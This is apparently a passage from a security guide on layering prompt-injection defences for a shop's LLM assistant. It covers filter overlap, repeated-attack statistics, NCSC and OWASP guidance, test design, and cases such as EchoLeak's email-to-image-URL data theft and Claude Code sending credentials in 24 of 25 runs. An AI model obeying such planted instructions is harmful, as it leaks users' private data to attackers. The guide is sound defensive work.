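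When one filter backs up another, the benefit depends on how often both miss the same attacks. Suppose the shop runs two content filters on each message, and each misses 10% of language attacks. If their failures are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If the second filter misses 60% of the attacks the first missed, 6% get past both. The second filter's overall miss rate is 10% in either case, so a buyer can't tell from its published detection rate which result to expect.

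Filters trained on the same public collections of attacks are likely to miss the same attacks. That may be one reason Le and colleagues gained so little from adding a third or fourth judge.

A WAF and a content filter mostly cover different attacks. Of the ten attacks assigned to controls earlier, both filters help only against the role-play, and there the WAF only limits repeated attempts. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore be wrong. A WAF misses every polite request for ten buyers' addresses, so if the content filter misses 10% of such requests, 10% get past both.

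Each filter backs up the shop's own code. The WAF helps if a developer has forgotten to parameterise a query, and the content filter helps if the check on who owns an order is broken.

One control may also catch what another misses if the two check different parts of the same attack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes such a pair. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic tested both on 129 browser tasks containing injections, with ten attempts at each. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without these safeguards and 0.08% (one in 1,290) succeeded with them.

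Anthropic says the two layers fail independently. The test can't confirm this because Anthropic gives results only for the two layers together, and one very good layer could have produced the same figure.

The system card also reports a test of the probes alone on coding tasks. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, so they let through about 30% of the attacks that would have worked. For Opus 5, they let through about a third. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, so they let through about 90%, though this figure is based on only 36 successes in 8,000 attempts without the probes and 33 with them. Still, an operator can't assume that a backup that works well behind one model will work as well behind another.

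### When attackers try again

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At 60 requests a minute, 100 attempts take less than two minutes.

The model reads a planted review again whenever a customer asks about the kettle, so the attack has repeated chances to work without further effort by the attacker. If the shop stores one content filter verdict per review, a review that the filter missed stays in use until someone rechecks it.

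Real attempts are not independent, as published tests of several models show. The last column is calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
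| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | About 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and the last two rows from the Opus 5 system card. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so only the last two rows allow a comparison between models. However, Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol through its public service, so its result may partly reflect extra safeguards.

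In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but less than independence would predict. The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one task and never on nine others. Its average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken the one weak task and none of the others, so 10% of the tasks are broken instead of the 63% that independence would predict. The shop is still exposed if the attacker can choose the weak task.

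An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic therefore warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it tests its models against attackers who adapt.

### Why the NCSC expects no complete fix

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, advises developers not to count on better filters and models eventually reducing these rates to zero. Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so developers have no such distinction to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

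Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or run a detector. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They can make an attack less likely to succeed. He is more sceptical of blocking known phrases and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

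He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable", so developers have to use ordinary code to limit what a misled system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not be suitable for an LLM.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The customer in the first example asked about an order and about other buyers' opinions in one message. Under this rule, a prompt that contains strangers' reviews shouldn't have access to the customer's orders. The shop could split the question into two prompts, one with the order-lookup function and no reviews, and one with the reviews and no tools.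 The application would display both answers without passing either to the other prompt. This takes an extra model call, but a planted review could no longer reach the order.

The argument is consistent with successful attacks becoming rare. In Anthropic's coding test without extra safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with extended thinking. But attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and against Opus 5 they succeeded at least once on 13 of them. Whether an operator can accept such a rate depends on how much damage one success can do.

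### What filters still contribute

Filters are still useful despite the NCSC's argument. A filter that catches 95% of attempts leaves a twentieth as many for the other controls to handle. It also produces alarms, and if attempts are independent, an attacker triggers 19 of them on average before getting through.

The shop can act on those alarms by suspending an account after five of them. The attacker then has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) of getting an attack past the filter before the suspension. Without it, he would eventually get through. He can open more accounts, so the shop should make that difficult. Staff should look at the messages before closing an account permanently, because a customer who keeps asking how to override the kettle's shut-off may cause five false alarms in a row.

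Detection is especially useful before the model acts. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has made an agent send data out, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. A filter's alarm may be the only sign that something was wrong with the text the agent read.

Some vendors argue that filters should never be the main control. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a post by the gateway vendor Zuplo, recommends relying on identity checks, narrow access tokens, a short list of tools and limits on outbound connections. Zuplo sells several of these controls. The post repeats Willison's remark that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. That standard is fair for attacks that expose customers' orders, but too strict for attempts to make the assistant swear, which no permission check can prevent.

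A content filter has little chance of stopping a malicious instruction that a user submits unknowingly, as an exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A tester emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, a programming assistant. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told the assistant to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was no conflict with the user's wishes for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls outside the model would have worked, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the assistant's reach.

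Asking a person to approve each step is a weak substitute. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. The shop should therefore ask customers to confirm only rare actions, such as cancelling an order.

### What the official guidance asks for

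OWASP's website dates its current list of LLM risks August 3, 2026. In a September announcement of the list (OWASP, 2026), project founder Steve Wilson says developers should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. According to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, a post by the security vendor Mend.io, the project's leaders open the list with similar advice, telling developers to build a system in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

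OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated standard meant to help developers enforce limits on agents while they run. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says in the same announcement that the experts' ranking and the incident records agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. His firm sells security for agents, but his advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach matches the NCSC's.

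NIST's guidance is spread over several documents. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026) mentions the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and a 2024 supplement on generative AI that covers prompt injection. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, also applies. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches the steps of one attack to controls in that catalogue, including input validation, least privilege (giving each component only the permissions it needs), limits on where information may flow, and monitoring.

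ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as TS 104 223. David C aligns his advice with this standard and groups it under four headings. Developers and the people responsible for risk should know about prompt injection, the design should limit the system's actions, techniques such as marking data should make attacks harder, and operators should monitor the system. He suggests logging tool calls and, where appropriate, the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. In the shop, a series of lookups for orders that don't belong to the customer could be an early warning of an attack.

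In its guidance on indirect prompt injection, Microsoft says traditional input validation is insufficient and recommends combining probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, with deterministic ones, which apply fixed rules. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the company does this itself by marking untrusted text in prompts, running a content filter called Prompt Shields, asking for users' consent, and blocking known ways of sending data out.

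### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

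The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Instructions in the email told Copilot to find sensitive information and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The chat window then fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

Reddy and Gujral identify three defences that should have prevented this. A classifier checked for prompt injection but missed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient. An output filter removed links to outside sites but didn't recognise every way of writing a link. A Content Security Policy restricted where the browser could load images from, but one of the permitted Microsoft services could fetch outside addresses for the attacker.

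If each defence missed 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who studies each defence and builds one email that gets past them all. The last two gaps were consistent flaws in the rules, so the same trick would probably have worked every time.

The layers did make the attack harder to develop. If the classifier or the link filter had worked, the attack would have failed. If the Content Security Policy had worked, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. A WAF would probably not have helped, since the instructions arrived by email and the employee's question was ordinary.

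Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak therefore proves that the attack worked on a widely used product, but not how often such attacks happen. Willison (2025) notes that researchers had already found similar data theft in a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

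Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot never put outsiders' emails in the same part of a prompt as internal documents. Marking outside text with tags is a weaker version of this, because the model may ignore the tags. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot. When such an option is on, Copilot can't use a customer's email to answer a question, even if the answer is in it.

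Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work. Its network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that same service. The rules allowed the upload because they checked only the destination. Anthropic's fix also checks that each request carries the session's own access token.

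In both cases a deterministic control worked as configured, but its rule allowed too much. If the shop's assistant may connect to the delivery firm's website, for instance, someone has to check what else a visitor can do through that site, such as submit text that other people can read.

### Testing the layers together

Testing each control alone would not have revealed the combination of gaps that EchoLeak used. So the shop should also test the whole application, using a copy with invented customers and orders.

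The testers first collect attacks for all three routes, perhaps 100 against the web software, 100 that manipulate what the assistant says, and 100 that try to reach the database, the browser or another downstream component through the model. For each attack, they write down in advance what counts as success, then check for it in the database, the network log or the browser. If they relied on the assistant's reply, they could miss a successful attack, as may have happened in the TicketOracle experiment.

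They also replay 10,000 harmless requests, including long conversations, pasted code and messages with suspicious words. False positives add up across layers. If a WAF and a content filter wrongly block different requests, the shop loses the customers from both groups.

The testers then repeat all the tests with each layer switched off in turn. The numbers below are invented. "Application checks" stands for input validation, the check on who owns an order, and the confirmation button.

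| Layers switched off | Web attacks that succeeded, of 100 | Language attacks that succeeded, of 100 | Attacks through the model that succeeded, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 | 0 | 38 |
| WAF | 9 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| Content filter | 2 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| Application checks | 11 | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Content filter and application checks | 11 | 61 | 70 | 17 |

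Here, switching off the WAF affects only the web attacks, and switching off the content filter affects only the language attacks, so the two filters cover different attacks and neither backs up the other.

The application checks stop all the attacks through the model even without the content filter, so switching off the filter alone doesn't reveal its effect. With those checks off, 70 attacks succeed without the filter and 23 with it, so the filter is a backup that misses about a third of these attacks. The testers therefore have to switch off some layers in pairs as well. The runs without a content filter also show what could happen if the filter has an outage and the application lets messages through.

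Each attack should be tried many times, because a model may refuse it nine times and comply the tenth. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the shop should do the same. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use, where the model operates a screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 tasks, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14 tasks. A developer can look for a specific fault in that one task, but the coding results suggest a more general weakness.

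For the table, the shop could count an attack as successful if any of 50 attempts works. Every attempt should start in a new conversation, since earlier refusals can affect later ones. A skilled tester should also spend a few days adapting the attacks to how the application responds, with the normal rate limits on. The staff who watch the alarms shouldn't know when this test will happen. If the tester makes 2,000 attempts and no one notices, the shop has a monitoring problem even if every attempt fails.

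Even if none of 100 different attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 3%. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded on any of the 129 tasks with both safeguards on, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3% by the same calculation. Both limits assume that real attacks will resemble the tested ones, which nobody can guarantee.

The shop should decide before the test which results would justify a launch. It might require that no attack reads another customer's data or changes an order, even with the content filter off. It might accept 14 successful language attacks if the worst of them produces only an embarrassing answer. In the invented results, the false positives would still delay the launch. At 20,000 messages a day, 38 wrongly blocked requests in 10,000 means 76 a day, and the shop had decided to accept at most 20. It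 would have to adjust the rules and the threshold, then run the attacks again.

If a planted review can cancel an order when the content filter is off, the shop needs to redesign the assistant, because a stricter filter threshold would only make the cancellation less likely. The shop could add a confirmation button or keep the cancel function out of prompts that contain reviews. If it can do neither, it should leave cancellations to its order page.

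A layer is a candidate for removal if switching it off makes no difference, whether the layer it is meant to back up is on or off. Suppose a second content filter stops one more attack in 300 but blocks 30 more harmless requests in 10,000 and adds a second to every answer. The shop would probably do better without that filter. The shop should be more careful about removing the WAF on the same grounds, because a test can include only known attacks, and the WAF may be the quickest way to block attacks on a flaw disclosed next month.

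The shop should repeat the test when it adds a tool, changes a supplier or switches models, even to a more capable one. Without extra safeguards and with extended thinking on, 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.31% and 0.93%.
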